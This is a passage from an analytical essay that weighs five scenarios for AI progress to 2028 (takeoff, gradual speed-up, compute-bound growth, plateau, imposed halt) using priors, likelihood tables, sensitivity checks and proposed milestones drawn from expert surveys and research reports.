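To divide up the remaining 92 per cent, the sceptical set borrows from a larger survey. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public which of three scenarios would best match AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one it can do almost all the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one it surpasses people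 at most cognitive and physical tasks. The averages were as follows:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These scenarios describe a level of ability in 2030, not the pace of progress in 2028, so they do not map neatly onto the five columns. Respondents had no option below the slow scenario, so it covers everything from a modest advance to no progress at all. The sceptical set assigns 30 per cent to a plateau, which is two-thirds of the superforecasters' 45 per cent. It assigns 45 per cent to compute-bound growth and 12 per cent to a gradual speed-up.

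That leaves 5 per cent for an imposed halt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Restricting a release is much milder than stopping large training runs for six months. If one restriction in ten went that far, the chance of a legal halt by 2028 would be 2.5 per cent. The other 2.5 per cent covers war and financial collapse.

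The takeoff-leaning set starts from Kokotajlo's spring forecast, which gave AI an even chance of automating coding by mid-2028. If the pace of progress reached the column's threshold in six out of ten of those futures, which is a generous guess, takeoff would have a prior of 30 per cent. The forecast is also fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The other priors are 25 per cent for a gradual speed-up, 30 for compute-bound growth, 5 for a plateau and 10 for a halt, since a takeoff would give governments more reason to step in.

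The next step is to multiply each prior by its column's combined likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of the products. For takeoff in the sceptical set, 8 per cent of 18.4 is 1.47, which is 13 per cent of the total of 11.2.

| | Takeoff | Gradual speed-up | Compute-bound growth | Plateau | Imposed halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined likelihood (per thousand) | 18.4 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 17.8 |
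| Sceptical prior | 8% | 12% | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| Prior × likelihood | 1.47 | 2.34 | 5.83 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **Sceptical result** | **13%** | **21%** | **52%** | **6%** | **8%** |
| Takeoff-leaning prior | 30% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Prior × likelihood | 5.53 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| **Takeoff-leaning result** | **34%** | **30%** | **24%** | **1%** | **11%** |

Reserving 10 per cent for futures that none of the columns cover would cut each of these figures by a tenth, so 52 would become 47 and 34 would become 31.

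There is some reason to trust the sceptical set less. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though on a set of only 15 problems. The next spring, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covered METR's time horizon, measured here at an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected the record to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.

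But a panel that underestimates benchmark scores has underestimated steady progress, which compute-bound growth and takeoff predict equally well. The panel's misses are a good reason to lower the sceptic's 30 per cent for a plateau, but they give little reason to raise the 8 per cent for takeoff.

### Why the rankings differ

The plateau comes last in all three rankings, which agree on little else. An imposed halt ranks first on inconsistency scores alone but fourth with either set of priors, because very few forecasters would start by giving it much chance.

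The scores also put takeoff behind compute-bound growth, by two minuses to one, although the likelihoods slightly favour takeoff. The table uses the same mark for evidence of different strengths. One of takeoff's minuses is for the shortages, which shift the odds by only an eighth, while compute-bound growth's minus is for the TasteVal evidence, which is twice as likely under takeoff. The scores also ignore takeoff's plus for coding uplift, which favours it by another 1.3 to 1.

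In the sceptical set, compute-bound growth leads because it started with a much higher prior, though the evidence narrows its lead over takeoff. The evidence favours takeoff by 1.4 to 1, so takeoff comes out ahead for anyone whose prior on it was more than about 70 per cent of their prior on compute-bound growth.

### Which rows carry the result

The table below applies Heuer's step 6 by removing each row of the matrix in turn, then making three larger changes. It leaves out the gradual speed-up and the imposed halt, which change less.

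| Change | Sceptical: takeoff | Sceptical: compute-bound | Sceptical: plateau | Takeoff-leaning: takeoff | Takeoff-leaning: compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 52% | 6% | 34% | 24% |
| Remove index and time horizons | 15% | 47% | 8% | 37% | 21% |
| Remove mathematics | 12% | 52% | 9% | 33% | 26% |
| Remove coding uplift | 10% | 55% | 9% | 30% | 28% |
| Remove pace against *AI 2027* | 13% | 52% | 6% | 34% | 24% |
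| Remove DeepMind's report | 19% | 44% | 5% | 42% | 18% |
| Remove TasteVal | 8% | 63% | 9% | 26% | 36% |
| Remove chips and electricity | 14% | 50% | 6% | 36% | 22% |
| Remove calls for legal limits | 12% | 53% | 8% | 33% | 26% |
| Merge index, mathematics and uplift | 11% | 50% | 13% | 32% | 26% |
| Reverse TasteVal | 5% | 74% | 9% | 19% | 53% |
| Reverse DeepMind's report | 23% | 33% | 4% | 45% | 11% |

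TasteVal is the most influential row. Without it, compute-bound growth leads in both sets. This is uncomfortable because TasteVal is a single study of eight tasks with a wide uncertainty range.

Reversing the row means swapping the figure for takeoff with that for compute-bound growth, and the figure for a gradual speed-up with that for a plateau. Someone could defend the reversal by giving more weight to the study's results that favour compute-bound growth. On this view, the study shows that AI has become good at exercises but the limits on real research have not changed. With the row reversed, compute-bound growth rises to 53 per cent even in the takeoff-leaning set.

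Google DeepMind's report comes second. A forecaster who discounted it and took the lab chief's November interview about self-improvement at face value would reverse the row. Reversing it puts compute-bound growth at 33 per cent in the sceptical set, a point ahead of a gradual speed-up at 32, and raises takeoff to 45 per cent in the takeoff-leaning set.

The first three rows overlap because they all depend on the best models having kept improving. Merging them into one row counts that improvement only once, with likelihoods of 75, 75, 70, 45 and 65 per cent in the order of the columns. The sceptic's probability of a plateau then rises from 6 to 13 per cent, but the leading hypothesis in each set stays the same. The coding uplift row would provide little evidence if the true figure were METR's 1.2 and barely growing, and removing that row changes neither leading hypothesis.

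In the inconsistency scores, by contrast, the imposed halt stays in first place whichever evidence is deleted, because it has no minuses. The other positions change easily. Compute-bound growth ties with the halt if TasteVal is deleted, and a gradual speed-up does if DeepMind's report is deleted.

The evidence barely separates takeoff from a gradual speed-up. Their combined likelihoods are 18.4 and 19.5, and even the row that best separates them, DeepMind's report, has a ratio of only 45 to 55. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* would let the forecaster merge the two columns, and the merged column would have 34 per cent in the sceptical set and 64 per cent in the takeoff-leaning one. But whether the gains are self-reinforcing matters a great deal to anyone planning for 2029, so it seems better to keep both columns and look for evidence that would separate them.

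### Milestones

A good milestone is much more probable under one column than under another, and many of the events people watch for are not. In METR's pilot, both groups said their forecasts would hardly change if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them expected it by 2027 anyway. The same goes for an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours, which the institute's median expert expected by 2030 and its median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four to five and a half months, it would go from Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours by the end of 2026. Takeoff, gradual speed-up and compute-bound growth all predict that, so only a long delay would be informative, as evidence for a plateau.

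The pilot also included a harder event, AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month. Conditional on that event, the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8 to 18 per cent. The odds rose from 0.087 to 0.22, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median rose from 20 to 20.5 per cent, a ratio of about 1. These ratios are rough because each median comes from a few people.

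Three more milestones come from experiments proposed by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI. They argue that estimates of the returns to research rest on such poor data that we would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. The first would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves its software. The second would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The third would measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, a takeoff would look less likely. They admit that experiments won't settle the matter, and that only a few companies have enough compute to run the second one at full scale.

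The table sets out six milestones. The ratios are illustrative, apart from the first.

| Milestone | Threshold | Date | Likelihood ratio if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long research projects | AI beats human researchers in an independent test | End of 2027 | 1 to 2.5 for takeoff over the rest |
| Adjusted pace of the Epoch index | Above 1.5 in both halves of 2027, and higher in the second | January 2028 | 10 for takeoff over compute-bound growth, 2 over gradual speed-up |
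| A leading laboratory whose compute stops growing | Its best model gains 7.5 index points in a year while its compute grows by less than 10% | Mid-2028 | 5 for takeoff over compute-bound growth |
| Randomly assigned compute budgets | Researchers with a tenth of the compute achieve at least half the improvement | End of 2027 | 2.5 for takeoff over compute-bound growth |
| Small findings at large scale | Three-quarters of improvements still help in runs 1,000 times larger | End of 2027 | 1.5 for takeoff over compute-bound growth |
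| Share of progress due to data | More than half of software gains disappear when new methods use old data | End of 2027 | 2 for plateau over takeoff |

The ratios for the index assume that the probability of the pace staying above 1.5 in both halves of 2027 is 45 per cent if a takeoff is coming, 30 per cent if a gradual speed-up is coming and 6 per cent under compute-bound growth. If the pace does stay above 1.5, they assume that the second half is faster 70 per cent of the time before a takeoff and half the time otherwise, because half-year figures are noisy. The combined probabilities are 32, 15 and 3 per cent, in that order. This is the only one of the six milestones aimed at separating a takeoff from a gradual speed-up, which the 2026 evidence can't do, and it favours a takeoff by only about 2 to 1.

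The laboratory without new chips would be a natural experiment on the main dispute. On the earlier figures for OpenAI, research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 from compute and 0.33 × 0.85 from staff. Without growth in compute, only the staff term remains, so software growth would eventually fall from 1.1 to about 0.27 a year. Total progress, chips and software together, would fall to about a ninth of its old rate, or less than two index points a year. A gain of 7.5 points would therefore be a large surprise, but the laboratory could still draw on earlier research for a while or use its rivals' ideas, so the table gives the gain a 10 per cent chance under compute-bound growth, against 50 per cent under takeoff. That ratio of 5 would still change the sceptic's ranking, turning odds of 13 to 52 against takeoff into about 5 to 4 in favour.

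The threshold for the budget experiment also comes from the research model. If compute has a weight of 0.67, a tenth of the compute should give about 21 per cent of the research input. If researchers managed half of the research input with that much compute, that would imply a weight of about 0.3. With compute fixed, the returns of 1.2 to 1.9 estimated from published papers would then fall to between 0.8 and 1.3 instead of between 0.4 and 0.6, and a self-sustaining takeoff would be a real possibility.

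A missed milestone is usually weaker evidence than one that happens. The index has a 68 per cent chance of failing its test under takeoff and a 97 per cent chance under compute-bound growth, so a failure favours compute-bound growth by a ratio of only 1.4. An experiment that nobody runs has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The milestones also overlap. A laboratory that raced ahead without new chips would raise the index too, so the forecaster should judge each milestone in light of those that have already happened.

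None of the six bears on the halt column. A law that limits training itself would be the evidence to watch for there. The US government showed that it will act quickly when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, but that order concerned the use of finished models.

### Finding the cell where two people part

When the cells contain likelihoods, two analysts can quickly calculate which row they disagree on most. Each fills in the table alone and, in every row, divides the likelihood under one of the two disputed hypotheses by the likelihood under the other. They then compare lists to find the row where their ratios are furthest apart.

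Suppose two forecasters agree on every cell of the matrix above except those in the TasteVal row, which the second forecaster reverses. His ratio of takeoff to compute-bound growth in that row is 2 and hers is a half, so their ratios differ by a factor of four. He can then ask her why. If she thinks that skill on 40-hour exercises will not carry over to large training runs, the test of whether small findings hold at large scale is relevant to their disagreement, and they can agree beforehand on which results would change whose mind. This would probably be quicker and more productive than arguing about whether a takeoff is coming.

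The largest gap will often be in the priors. The sceptical set starts with odds of 8 to 45 for takeoff against compute-bound growth, and the takeoff-leaning set starts with 30 to 30. These differ by a factor of 5.6, which is more than any row contributes. The matrix has no cell that explains a prior, but conditional questions can help show why priors differ, as they did in METR's pilot. Before any condition, the experts' odds of a threefold acceleration were 2.9 times the superforecasters'. On the condition that AI could beat people at month-long research, they were only 1.2 times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would get that far.

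Two people can also agree on every cell and still disagree about what happens after 2028, whichever column turns out to be right. Karger and colleagues, for example, found that experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve.
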